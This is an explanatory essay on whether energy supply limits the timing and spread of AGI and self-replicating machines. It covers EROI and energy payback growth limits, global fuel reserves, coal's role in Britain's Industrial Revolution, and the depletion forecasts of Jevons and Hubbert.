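# How energy supply limits the timing of advanced machines and self-replicating technology

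## The question and the quantities it turns on

It takes energy to move, heat, light or compute anything, and industrial societies get most of theirs by burning coal, oil and gas. Machines such as steam engines and data centres need energy both to run and to be built, since people must mine, smelt and assemble their parts. The same would be true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI able to replace human labour across the economy, and of self-replicating machinery, which could build working copies of itself from raw materials. Neither exists yet, and the question is whether energy supply determines when they could appear and how fast they could spread.

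People who argue about this often run three claims together:

1. Energy runs short first. Cheap fossil fuels give out, industry shrinks, and nobody has the means to build the advanced machines. Some people have held that depletion rules out human-level AI altogether. This is the depletion claim.
2. Power arrives too slowly. There may be plenty of fuel and sunlight, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so the machines come late. This is the construction claim.
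3. Energy caps the copying. Once self-replicating machines exist, every copy costs energy to build, and the existing machines can only supply that energy so fast. This is the speed-limit claim.

The depletion claim concerns a stock. Testing it requires estimates of how much fuel remains, how the cost of extraction rises as the best deposits are used up, and when the machines would otherwise arrive, since a fuel that lasts a century is no obstacle to something twenty years off. The construction claim concerns a rate, so testing it means comparing how many gigawatts the world adds in a year with how many the new machines would draw, which a survey of oil reserves can't settle. The speed-limit claim concerns the ratio between the energy it takes to build a power system and the energy the system then delivers each year. That ratio would still matter on a planet with unlimited fuel, and it might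 be very favorable even without fuel if solar panels took little enough energy to make.

In practice too, a large stock of energy does not guarantee a high rate of supply. When hostilities in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping in early 2026, the world lost the Persian Gulf's oil and gas exports, although the reserves were still there. India has abundant sunshine and set records for growth in solar and wind generation in 2025, but a shortage of transmission lines kept it from absorbing more, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the standard annual compilation of energy data.

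### Energy, power and what is left in the ground

Energy is an amount, in joules or kilowatt-hours. Power is energy per unit of time, in watts. A kettle with a power of 2 kilowatts uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours of energy, or 360,000 joules, when it boils for three minutes. World figures need larger units, such as the exajoule (EJ, a billion billion joules) and the terawatt (TW, a trillion watts). One terawatt sustained for a year comes to 31.5 EJ. The world's energy supply in 2025 was about 600 EJ, an average of 19 TW. This is a little over 2 kilowatts per person, enough to run one such kettle continuously for everyone alive.

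Fuel reserves are what companies can extract profitably with present technology. *World coal total proved reserves at end of 2014*, a table from KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre, defines proved reserves in the usual way, as fuel that is reasonably certain to be recoverable under existing economic and operating conditions. Resources include reserves and all other fuel that geologists know or estimate to exist and that someone might one day extract. If the price of fuel doubles, reserves grow even though the amount in the ground has not changed, because more of it is now profitable to extract.

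Reserves can change for reasons other than burning fuel. France's gas reserves fell by nearly 65% in 2024, from 16.4 to 5.7 billion cubic metres, which the Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ survey reveals increase in global oil & gas gas reserves* attributes to a probable reclassification. The German federal geological institute, BGR, estimated the world's non-renewable energy reserves at about 38,700 EJ for the end of 2007 in *Energy Resources 2009* (2009) and at 37,646 EJ for 2013 in *Energy Study 2014* (2014). Reserves fell by only about 1,000 EJ between those estimates, although the world burned several hundred exajoules of fuel each year, so new discoveries and new estimates must have replaced much of what was burned. The German oil and gas producers' association, BVEG, notes in *Erdöl* (2025) that a reserves figure alone cannot show how long the oil will last.

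Depletion means using up the part of a finite stock that is easiest to extract, so that the next unit takes more energy and capital. Extraction can stop being worthwhile long before the stock runs out.

### The energy cost of getting energy

Energy return on energy invested (EROI) measures this as the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy people use to obtain it. If someone burns one litre of diesel in a chainsaw and a truck to bring home firewood with as much energy as twenty litres, the firewood has an EROI of 20. The energy of the other nineteen litres is net energy, which is what remains for uses other than obtaining energy. EROI falls when the nearby woods are gone and the truck has to drive further.

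Embodied energy is the energy it takes to make a thing from raw materials. Aluminium takes about 76 megajoules a kilogram to make, so a 14-gram drinks can embodies about one megajoule, enough to boil a kettle three times. The smelter used most of this energy, and it is not stored in the can. The energy payback time of anything that produces energy is how long it must run to deliver the energy it took to build. A rooftop solar panel that took 500 kilowatt-hours to make and yields 500 kilowatt-hours a year has a payback time of one year, about the same as large silicon solar farms today.

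EROI and payback time are easy to confuse, but they can rank the same two machines in opposite orders. If construction accounts for nearly all the energy spent on a source, its EROI is its working life divided by its payback time. A sturdy panel that pays back in a year and lasts twenty-five has an EROI of 25, while a flimsy one that pays back in a month and lasts a year has an EROI of 12. Over its lifetime, the sturdy panel returns about twice as much energy per unit invested. But the flimsy panel is much better for making more panels, because it produces the energy needed for a copy twelve times sooner. EROI is therefore the relevant measure for arguments about depletion and surplus, and payback time for arguments about top speed.

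A self-replicating system is a set of machines that can make a working copy of the whole set, including its energy supply, from raw materials. A potato patch replicates itself from soil, air, water and sunlight. The closest machine equivalent is the whole industrial economy, which produces more mines, mills and power stations, but people still do much of the work. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a system can supply. A desktop 3D printer that prints its own plastic brackets but needs someone to buy its motors and chips has partial closure, with zero closure in energy if it runs off a wall socket. The number of such printers can grow no faster than the deliveries of motors and chips.

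### How fast a system can grow on its own energy

Suppose a system of panels and factories delivers *P* units of energy a year and has an energy payback time of *T* years. By the definition of payback time, every extra unit of yearly output costs *T* units of energy to build. If the system grows at a continuous rate *r*, it adds yearly output at the rate *r* × *P*, and building that much costs *T* × *r* × *P* each year. Divide by the *P* that the system delivers, and the result is the share of output that has to go back into building:

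share reinvested = *r* × *T*

A system that runs on its own output can reinvest at most all of it, so *r* × *T* cannot exceed 1, and *r* cannot exceed 1/*T*.

With a payback time of one year and growth of 25% a year, *r* × *T* is 0.25, so a quarter of the output goes into new capacity and the rest is free for other uses. The doubling time for continuous growth is 0.69 divided by *r*, which here is 2.8 years. Growth reaches its limit, an *r* of 1 per year, when all the output goes into new capacity. Capacity then doubles every 0.69 years, or about 250 days, and better management can shorten that time only by shortening *T*. With a payback time of one month, the limit rises to 12 per year and the shortest possible doubling time falls to three weeks.

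The one-quarter case is close to what happened in 2025. Solar generation grew by about 30% that year, according to the Energy Institute, which corresponds to a continuous rate of about 0.26 a year. If energy payback takes about a year, building the new panels used energy equal to roughly a quarter of what the world's panels delivered, whether or not that energy came from solar power.

A young solar industry can grow faster than 1/*T* while it draws on existing coal plants and dams. The ceiling applies only once the new system provides most of the energy supply, or where there is no older supply to draw on.

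The bare formula also gives only an upper limit, 1/*T*, on the growth rate, and actual growth may be much slower. Equipment wears out, and if one panel in twenty-five fails each year, the share reinvested in the example rises from 25% to 29%. Builders use the energy days or months before a panel delivers any, and building the factories takes energy too. More refined payback calculations include both and give a lower maximum growth rate. It may also take longer to expand the supply of steel, machine tools or chips than the supply of energy.

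### The size of the flows and the stocks

Primary energy is energy as it enters the economy, before power stations and engines convert it into useful forms. The Energy Institute puts the world total for 2025 at 600.31 EJ, 86% of it from fossil fuels. It puts electricity generation at 32,202 terawatt-hours. Above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre facing the Sun. Multiplied by the area of the Earth's disc, that comes to about 174,000 TW, of which clouds, air and ground reflect roughly 30% back to space.

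The stocks are less certain. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists' *2025 Global Oil and Gas Outlook* puts proven gas reserves at 7,743 trillion cubic feet. Recent world totals for oil and coal are harder to find. The Energy Institute's *Methodology 2025* notes that the Institute did not update its coal reserves tables in 2025. Commonly quoted figures are about 1.7 trillion barrels of oil and 1.1 trillion tonnes of coal. Together with gas, they come to about 40,000 EJ, which is at least in the same range as BGR's all-fuel total for 2013.

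The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* reports 7,934,500 tonnes of identified recoverable uranium resources at the start of 2023. This category is broader than reserves. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency and joint publisher of the survey, it includes inferred deposits as well as reasonably assured ones. It covers uranium at prices up to 260 dollars a kilogram, according to the copy of the survey's summary at the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear power. Today's reactors get about half a petajoule (a two-thousandth of an exajoule) of heat from a tonne of natural uranium.

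| Quantity | Amount | In exajoules | For scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World primary energy use, 2025 | – | 600 a year | 19 TW on average | Energy Institute |
| World electricity generation, 2025 | 32,202 TWh | 116 a year | 3.7 TW on average | Energy Institute |
| Electricity generation added, 2024 to 2025 | 855 TWh | 3.1 a year | 0.1 TW on average | Energy Institute |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 TW | 5.5 million a year | 9,000 times primary energy use | geometry |
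| Oil reserves | about 1.7 trillion barrels | about 10,000 | about 50 years of 2025 oil use | round figure |
| Gas reserves, 2025 | 7,743 trillion cubic feet | about 7,900 | about 50 years of 2025 gas use | AAPG |
| Coal reserves | about 1.1 trillion tonnes | about 22,000 | about 130 years of 2025 coal use | round figure |
| Uranium, identified recoverable, 2023 | 7.93 million tonnes | about 4,000 | about 130 years of 2025 nuclear output | OECD Nuclear Energy Agency |
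| All non-renewable reserves, 2013 | – | 37,646 | about 60 years of 2025 primary energy use | BGR |
| All non-renewable resources, 2013 | 15 times reserves | about 565,000 | about 940 years of 2025 primary energy use | BGR |

The years in the table are stock divided by present use. They would fall quickly if the economy grew fast, and rise if higher prices or better methods turned resources into reserves. The figure for uranium could rise the most, because reactors now split only a small part of it. Breeder reactors, which convert the rest into usable fuel, could in principle get more than a hundred times as much heat from each tonne.

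An exajoule of coal also does less useful work than an exajoule of solar electricity. The Energy Institute measures a coal plant by the heat in its fuel and a solar farm by the electricity it sends out, and about two thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat. So replacing all 600 EJ would take much less than 600 EJ of electricity.

Sunlight can't be used up as coal can, but it is much less concentrated. The Earth intercepts as much solar energy in just under an hour as humans use in a year. A good site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and a panel might turn a fifth of that into electricity. Supplying 19 TW that way would take about 475,000 square kilometres of panels, a little less than the area of Spain, before allowing for storage, transmission or the gaps between rows.

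The small number in the table is for new electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that solar alone provided a record 600 terawatt-hours of the growth in generation that year. Generation has also been the easiest part of the system to expand. The consultancy Kearney warns in its foreword to the Energy Institute's review that grids and storage are not expanding at the same rate.

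## Coal and the first industrial machines

Britain built the first economy that depended on machines, mostly between 1750 and 1870, and by the end of that period coal-fired engines supplied about nine tenths of its industrial power. Britain is therefore a good place to look for evidence that energy supply can decide when a new kind of machine appears. Economic historians mostly agree on how much coal people burned, but they have argued for decades about what would have happened without it.

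### An economy fed by land

Before coal, people drew nearly all their energy from recently grown plants, with a little from wind and water. Fields fed the workers, horses and oxen whose muscles did most of the mechanical work, and woodland supplied fuel for heat. Iron production also depended on woodland, since smelters burned charcoal. The historian E. A. Wrigley points out in a column for VoxEU, an economics website, that plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them.

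Growth in such an economy tended to limit itself. To supply weavers with more wool, farmers had to turn cropland into pasture, which left less grain to feed the weavers. Farmers could plough poorer land or work the good land harder, but either way the extra work yielded less and less. Adam Smith and David Ricardo, two of the founders of economics, wrote during the Industrial Revolution and concluded that wages and profits must eventually fall and growth must stop.

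A coal mine takes up very little land. Like wood, coal stores energy from photosynthesis, but it built up over millions of years, so miners could bring up far more heat in a year than the country's woods could grow. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley (2010) calculates how much woodland would have supplied the same heat as England's coal. He assumes that an acre of wood, cut no faster than it grows back, yields as much heat each year as a ton of coal. English mines produced about 11.2 million tons in 1800, so replacing that coal would have taken about 11.2 million acres of woodland, or 35% of England's 32 million acres. The share would have been 13% in 1750 and 150% in 1850.

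On this assumption, woodland yields about a quarter of a watt per square metre. A solar panel yields roughly a hundred times as much from the same area, so a limit that was severe for an economy running on wood need not be severe for one that can capture sunlight in other ways.

Nobody would have planted those forests. Fuel would have become expensive long before then, and people would have burned less of it and made less iron. The woodland figures show how far coal carried the economy beyond what its own land could support, but they don't measure how much poorer the country would have been without coal. They do show roughly when land would have become a limit. Finding another 13% of the land for firewood would have been painful in 1750, finding 35% in 1800 would hardly have been practical, and by 1850 there would not have been enough land.

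The table shows the historian Paul Warde's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, which Wrigley reproduces. A petajoule is a thousandth of an exajoule.

| Decade | All energy (petajoules a year) | From coal (petajoules a year) | Coal's share | Average power per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 65 | 7 | 11% | 650 watts |
| 1700s | 169 | 84 | 50% | 940 watts |
| 1750s | 231 | 141 | 61% | 1,110 watts |
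| 1800s | 517 | 409 | 79% | 1,660 watts |
| 1850s | 1,835 | 1,689 | 92% | 3,060 watts |

By the 1850s, the average person in England and Wales used more energy than the average person in the world does now. These figures measure energy inputs, and much of the heat escaped up chimneys. The population grew about sixfold over the period, while the energy from all sources other than coal grew only two and a half times. Without coal, energy use per person would have fallen by more than half.

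### Cheap coal came before the engine

Coal already supplied half of England's energy by 1700, before a practical steam engine existed anywhere. The blog post *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* says that coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century and attributes the change to demand for heat. Rising firewood prices were a major cause. Between the 1580s and the 1610s, the price the abbey college at Westminster paid for a bundle of firewood rose by more than 80%, while the price of coal in London barely changed, according to figures that Wrigley cites. Households burned more than half the coal, and by 1700 brewers, salt boilers, brickmakers and glassmakers had largely switched to it as well.

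Nobody had a practical way to turn the heat from this coal into motion, so muscles, wind and water still did all the mechanical work. England therefore had a cheap and growing supply of energy for about a century before it had the steam engine. If cheap energy alone had determined the timing, we would expect the engine to have appeared earlier.

### How the engine and the mine helped each other

Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and outside air pressure pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. On every stroke, the steam had to reheat the cylinder that the water had just cooled. By commonly quoted figures, the early engines burned about 45 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, so around half a percent of the heat became useful work.

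An engine this wasteful was worth running at the mouth of a coal mine, where fuel cost almost nothing. The mines also needed it, because flooding had kept them from going below about 50 metres, according to the Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the Industrial Revolution*. With Newcomen's pumps they could go much deeper. The engine burned coal to reach more coal, with a net gain in energy. *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, a 2004 draft by the economic historians Clark and Jacks, puts the coal used for pumping and given to miners at 6% of the mines' total costs. Nearly all the remaining coal was net energy.

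Working engines gave builders something to improve. James Watt started on a better design in 1763, and by 1776 his engines were in commercial use. They condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot, and they needed perhaps a fifth as much coal as the first Newcomen engines. In the 1780s Watt adapted the engine to turn a shaft, so it could drive a mill as well as a pump. The best engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed about 2 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Each saving made it worthwhile to run engines where coal cost a little more, usually a little further from a mine.

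Meanwhile coal became cheaper in those places, partly because the coal trade paid for better transport. Carting coal ten miles roughly doubled its price, but carrying it by water cost about a twentieth as much per ton-mile. A mine often sends coal in bulk to one town, so a canal between the two can repay its cost. Grain and firewood come from thousands of scattered fields and woods, along roads that each carry too little traffic to justify much spending. Of the 165 canal acts that Parliament passed between 1758 and 1802, 90 were for canals expected to carry mainly coal. In Northampton coal cost 30 pence a hundredweight in 1750, compared with 4 pence at the pit. The price fell to 21 pence after engineers made the river Nene navigable, and to 11 or 12 after a canal came within four miles of the town. Colliery owners also laid some of the early railways, and locomotives first replaced horses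 on colliery lines.

Clark and Jacks found that the real price of coal near Newcastle rose moderately between the 1740s and the 1860s. This is evidence against the usual account of this feedback, in which coal also became cheaper at the mine. In London, the real price nearly halved over the same period because shipping and distribution became cheaper and taxes fell. At most, then, the pumps kept the price at the pit from rising faster as miners went deeper.

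Steam also spread slowly. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, quote estimates of the horsepower installed in Britain. Steam accounted for 35,000 of 170,000 horsepower in 1800, 165,000 of 350,000 in 1830, and 2,060,000 of 2,300,000 in 1870. Steam capacity doubled about every 13 years between 1800 and 1830, and about every 11 years between 1830 and 1870. In 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's first engine, steam supplied less than half of Britain's industrial horsepower, even though there was plenty of coal in the ground. Many early cotton mills ran on water wheels.

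### High wages and cheap coal

The engine was profitable at English coal mines, but this does not explain why people invented it in England rather than elsewhere. Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal and saved labour was worth developing there and hardly anywhere else.

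Whether an early engine saved money depended on the price of coal and the cost of the men and horses it replaced, as an example with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose an engine costs 4 shillings a day to own, burns a ton of coal a day, and does work for which men and horses would cost 15 shillings. In the 1740s good coal cost about 4.5 shillings a ton to extract in the north-east of England and sold for about 23 shillings in London. Near the pit the engine costs 8.5 shillings a day and saves its owner money. In London it costs 27 shillings, so nobody buys one. In a country where men and horses would do the work for 8 shillings, the engine loses money even near a pit with coal at 4.5 shillings, so an inventor there has no customers and no reason to keep improving it.

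If later engineers cut the coal to a quarter of a ton a day, the London engine costs 9.75 shillings and is cheaper than English labour. At the pit in the low-wage country, the engine costs a little over 5 shillings and is cheaper than labour there too. According to Allen, this is why the new machines stayed in Britain for decades and then spread once they were efficient enough for places with more expensive coal or cheaper workers.

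Allen's argument explains where the first industrial machines appeared better than it explains when. Coal had been cheap near English mines since at least Tudor times, so a pump engine would presumably have been profitable in 1650 if anyone had known how to build one. The prices he cites determine which inventions are worth pursuing, but not when inventors are able to make them.

### What Britain would have lost without its coal

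Clark and Jacks doubt that coal mattered much even to the pace of growth. Part of their evidence comes from more than 200 leases under which mine operators in the north-east paid landowners for each ton they extracted. If everyone had expected deeper coal to be far more expensive, a shallow seam would have been valuable, because its owner could wait for the price of coal to rise and lease the seam out later. Waiting is profitable whenever the rent per ton is likely to grow faster than money earning interest, so only a high rent would have persuaded him to let the miners in immediately.

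The rents were low, averaging about a tenth of the price of coal at the pithead. A simulation in which extraction costs rise steeply with depth gave rents of 42% of the price in the 1740s, about ten times the actual ones. Some coal owners were paid to keep their mines shut. A group of producers paid £300 a year to keep St Anthony's colliery, near the Tyne, out of production from 1734 to 1776, which would have made little sense if the owner had expected to gain by waiting. Clark and Jacks conclude that mines could have raised much more coal at little extra cost, and that output grew because demand did. They argue that the expansion could have happened at any time before 1760.

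This seems right for 1740 but less certain for 1700. By the 1740s Newcomen engines had been pumping mines for a generation, so owners already took pumps for granted. We would also expect low rents if owners thought mining methods would keep improving.

In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, Clark and Jacks (2007) consider what would have happened to Britain without coal. In one scenario, all of Europe lacks coal and Britain imports Baltic timber to supply the same heat. According to Fernihough and O'Rourke, the extra cost would have been at most 4% of GDP even in the 1860s, which a country growing at 2% a year would make up in two years.

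The weak point in Clark and Jacks's estimate is the timber supply. By Wrigley's rule of an acre per ton, the 74 million tons of coal that Britain mined each year in the 1850s correspond to about 300,000 square kilometres of forest, nearly the area of Finland. Buying that much timber would have driven up its price. Clark and Jacks accept that Baltic supplies would have come under strain by the 1860s, but point out that the textile industry had already transformed itself by the 1820s and 1830s, before energy could have become a serious constraint. Their estimate also includes only the price of the fuel, not what Britain learned by using it. It is hard to see who would have bought Newcomen's engine if it had to burn firewood at Baltic prices, and without those buyers Watt would have had no engine to improve.

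### Cities near coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke tested the importance of coal using the populations of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900. They measured the distance from each city to the nearest of 124 major coalfields, then compared how cities near coal and far from it grew before and after the new coal-using machines came into use. They controlled for lasting differences between cities, Europe's general growth, and whatever was happening in each state at the time. They also controlled for coasts, rivers, terrain and the suitability of the land for crops such as potatoes.

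Prospectors might have looked harder for coal near large cities, which would make coal look like a cause of growth when it was partly a result. To avoid this problem, the economists replaced the part of their coal measure that human choices could have influenced with distance to rock from the Carboniferous period, when most of Europe's black coal formed. That rock is about 300 million years old, so the size of a city could not have affected its location.

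Before 1750, being near coal made no difference to a city's growth. Afterwards, cities near coalfields grew substantially faster. Outside the United Kingdom the effect came later, as the machines spread. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) report the same break in the version published in *The Economic Journal*. In the 2014 paper, they also estimate the total effect by subtracting the advantage of being near coal from every city's population in 1900 and adding up what remains. By this estimate, the new coal technologies account for about 60% of the growth of Europe's cities between 1750 and 1900.

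The change in the pattern is convincing, but the 60% estimate needs more care. Fernihough and O'Rourke acknowledge that city populations are not the same as incomes. Some people who moved to cities near mines might otherwise have moved to other cities, yet the calculation counts them as growth for Europe. Without coal, some of the mills and workers would have gone to places with fast rivers. The coalfields were already there, and cities began to grow around them when people acquired machines that used coal. Fernihough and O'Rourke take no position on what caused those inventions.

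### The falling weight of land

Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2025), in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, studied the question using wages, population, land rents and capital in England over several centuries. Where land limits production, wages fall when the population grows, because each worker has less land to work with, and rise when a plague kills people. If wages and population both rise, something has made labour more productive. They found no productivity growth in England before 1600. Productivity grew considerably from 1600 to 1800, although population growth held wages down and so hid part of the gain. The population increased by about 45% between 1750 and 1800. In medieval conditions that would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but they held roughly steady. After about 1800, wages rose more in 60 years than in the previous 200.

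As population and capital grew rapidly from 1750 on, land should have become scarce and rents should have soared, but they stayed nearly flat. The economists infer that land had become less important to production, and that this change, rather than a general jump in productivity, explains much of the acceleration.

This is consistent with Wrigley's account, and the timing fits the spread of steam, but coal is not one of the inputs in the model. Imports would also have made Britain's own land matter less, since they gave it the produce of land overseas, including all the raw material for its cotton industry. Kenneth Pomeranz, whose *The Great Divergence* (2000) compares Europe with China, gives the New World a large share of the credit alongside coal. The economists Tepper and Borowiecki estimated the fastest population growth Britain could sustain, and attribute the breakout mainly to better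 technology and the shift out of agriculture, with a minor role for coal. The disagreement may partly be about which effects to attribute to coal, since Wrigley would say that coal allowed so much of the economy to shift out of agriculture.

### Knowledge, and coal that lay unused

The economic historian Joel Mokyr considers knowledge more important than coal to the Industrial Revolution. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he argues that scarcity influences what inventors work on but does not cause them to invent, and that without coal they would have worked on replacing it. *The Enlightened Economy* (2009) adds that the Industrial Revolution did not strictly need steam, and that steam did not strictly need coal. In his view, it needed a society in which scientists and craftsmen exchanged useful knowledge and people who tried new methods could profit from them.

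Newcomen's engine depended on scientific knowledge as well as coal. It condensed steam under a piston so that the weight of the air would push the piston down, and experimenters established that air has weight only in the middle of the seventeenth century. Before then, no one would have had a reason to build such an engine, however cheap coal was.

For centuries, coal in many places lay unused or was burned to heat homes and forges. Belgium and the Ruhr had large coalfields, but as late as the early 1850s, Belgium, France and Germany together mined less than a third as much coal as England and Wales, according to Wrigley. China also had large deposits. Pomeranz explains their limited use by their location in the north, far from the country's richest regions, and by poor ventilation and spontaneous fires in the mines, which a steam pump would not have fixed.

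A lack of coal did not obviously hold back some places. Mokyr observes that the Netherlands had peat and wind and could ship in coal, yet industrialized later than Belgium. Irish manufacturers paid 100 to 150% more for coal than British ones did, but outside metalworking fuel made up at most 4% of their costs. He estimates that the higher price added no more than 10% to total costs, which Ireland's low wages should have more than offset. By Allen's argument, however, low wages would also have removed the reason to buy machines. And fuel can be a small part of costs because it is cheap, as the historian Theo Balderston noted of the British cotton industry, which burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton around 1880.

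### Why coal did not fix the date

The case that energy supply determined when the first industrial machines appeared is weak. England had cheap coal for generations before it had the steam engine, and other countries had coal for longer without inventing one. The engine also depended on physics that was new at the time, and many of the first factories did not use it.

Coal sped up industrial growth once people had machines that could use it. It gave a very inefficient engine a place where it was worth running while engineers improved it, and it drew industry towards the coalfields so strongly that the effect is visible in the size of cities. The case that coal was an enabling condition is strongest for industry on the scale Britain had reached by the middle of the nineteenth century. Between 1800 and 1870 steam power grew almost sixtyfold, while all other sources of industrial power, mainly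 water, less than doubled. If coal had been more expensive, people would have built more water wheels, but probably not sixty times as many. Wrigley calls coal necessary but not sufficient, and credits it more with keeping growth going than with starting it.

Without coal, England would probably still have built its early cotton mills, and its industrial growth would then have slowed some time in the first half of the nineteenth century as fuel and land became scarce. The shortage would have limited how far the machines spread, a generation or two after they appeared. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons predicted a similar slowdown for Britain once it had used up its cheap coal. We can infer little from England's case about whether a society that already understood engines could rebuild industry without coal.

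## Forecasts that coal and oil would run out

People predicted the end of cheap fuel long before anyone connected it with AI. Around 1910 the US Geological Survey warned that the country was running out of crude oil. About ten years later a Michigan professor expected drivers to abandon their cars by the roadside for lack of petrol, according to an account from the IAEE, an association of energy economists. The depletion claim is right only if a forecast of this kind comes true soon enough to prevent advanced machines from being built.

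### Jevons and British coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons warned that coal would become more expensive as miners had to go deeper, and that British industry would stop growing and lose its lead to countries with cheaper coal. He did not predict that Britain would run out of coal, and called its mines "literally inexhaustible".

Jevons projected Britain's coal output by extending its recent growth. Reliable figures went back only to 1854, and from these he took a growth rate of 3.5% a year. At that rate, output would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 331 million in 1901 and 2,607 million in 1961, and would total about 100 billion tons over 110 years. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface, and the deepest mine at the time reached about 2,500 feet. Jevons thought that coal from an average depth of even 2,000 feet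 would cost manufacturers twice as much, so he concluded that growth would slow noticeably within a century.

The growth rate matters far more in this calculation than the amount of coal. At the 1861 rate of mining, Hull's 83 billion tons would have lasted nearly 1,000 years. If use instead grows at a continuous rate *r*, the stock lasts

years = ln(1 + *r* × stock ÷ present use) ÷ *r*

where ln is the natural logarithm. At Jevons's growth rate this comes to just over 100 years, and finding half as much coal again adds only about 12. Jevons understood this and attached little importance to the exact size of the stock.

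The book worried the government enough that it appointed a royal commission. In 1871 the commissioners put Britain's available coal at 146,480 million tons. The Spectator reported how long they thought it would last if use kept growing. The first row of the table, for no growth, is the stock divided by output of about 115 million tons a year.

| Assumed growth in coal use | How long the coal would last |
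|---|---|
| None | about 1,270 years |
| Use per person grows, but more and more slowly | 360 years |
| 3 million tons more each year | 276 years |
| Same rate of growth as before | 110 years |

Richard Price-Williams, who advised the commission, correctly argued that coal use had grown so fast only because steam power was new. British output grew by about 2.4% a year and peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data. Jevons's rate would have given about 500 million tonnes that year. Output never returned to its 1913 peak, so Jevons's figure for 1961 was at least nine times too high. In 2025 British mines produced 120,000 tonnes, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026).

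British coal output peaked in 1913, when there was still plenty of coal in the ground. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) attributes the peak mainly to the cost of labour. Between 1865 and 1913 the number of miners rose from 315,000 to 1.13 million, while the coal each produced in an hour fell by about a fifth, because seams were deeper and thinner and owners were slow to buy machines, which cut only 8.5% of British coal in 1913. German mines overtook British ones in productivity, the navy switched to oil, and British industry learned to use less coal for the same work. By the last quarter of 1925, British mines were raising 73% of their coal at a loss.

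Jevons correctly predicted that within a century coal would become too expensive for output to keep growing. He was too pessimistic about what would follow. Britain lost its industrial lead but stayed prosperous, partly by burning oil. Jevons had considered petroleum but dismissed it as "the Essence of Coal", scarcer than coal and already £15 a ton.

### Hubbert's curve

The geologist M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, made the most famous oil forecast at a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956. US oil output had grown by 7.9% a year between 1880 and 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) pointed out that no finite stock can support such growth for long. The country had taken 80 years to produce the first half of its oil to date and only 16 to produce the second.

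Yearly output of a finite fuel starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. The area under a graph of yearly output is the total amount that people ever extract, which can't be more than was in the ground to begin with. So anyone who knows the recoverable total knows the area under the curve, and if output is still rising, there is limited room left for it to rise further and then decline. Hubbert drew his first curves by hand. He later used the logistic equation, which gives a symmetrical bell shape:

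yearly output = *k* × *Q* × (1 − *Q* ÷ *U*)

Here *Q* is all the oil produced so far, *U* is the recoverable total and *k* is the early growth rate. While *Q* is small, output grows exponentially. As *Q* approaches *U*, the term in brackets shrinks towards zero and so does output. Output peaks when *Q* is half of *U*.

Hubbert estimated the total recoverable oil in the United States at 150 billion barrels. Producers had extracted 52.5 billion by the start of 1956, which left 22.5 billion before the halfway point. Extracting that much at the 1955 rate would take a little over nine years, which fits the peak he drew at about 1965. In case his total was too low, he drew a second curve for 200 billion barrels, which delayed the peak only until about 1970. For the world, he assumed 1,250 billion barrels and a peak around 2000. He thought nuclear power would replace oil, so he did not expect industrial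 society to end when oil declined.

US oil output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels compared with the 3 billion Hubbert had forecast, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Output then fell for 38 years, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008.

His opponents had made much worse forecasts of the peak. In the 1960s, Vincent McKelvey and his colleagues at the US Geological Survey estimated that the country would eventually produce around 650 billion barrels, and a 1962 letter by McKelvey implied nearly 1,000 billion, according to Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*. On the logistic curve, a total of 650 billion would put the peak at 325 billion barrels, more than the United States has produced so far.

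### Shale oil

Geologists had long known about oil in shale and other rocks so dense that it hardly flows to an ordinary well. Drillers learned to turn the well sideways and run it along the layer of rock, often for more than a mile. They then pump in water and sand at high pressure, which cracks the rock and props the cracks open so that the oil can flow out. (The "oil shale" that Hubbert listed separately is a different rock, which has to be heated before it yields any oil.)

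With these methods, US output passed its 1970 record in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, calculates that this was more than 13 times the 2019 figure on Hubbert's main curve. By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than Hubbert's higher estimate of total production. The US Energy Information Administration put crude output in 2025 at a record of about 13.6 million barrels a day, or roughly 5 billion barrels that year.

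Hubbert's own paper included an example of oil output recovering after a long decline. Illinois had an oil boom after 1905, when prospectors relied on the few rocks visible at the surface, and output then fell for 25 years. In 1937 prospectors began using the seismograph, which can detect buried structures, and by 1940 output was about four times the earlier peak. A curve with a single peak, fitted to Illinois output in 1930, would have badly underestimated later production. Hubbert knew this and even expected a third boom in Illinois, but he still drew a curve with a single peak for the country as a whole.

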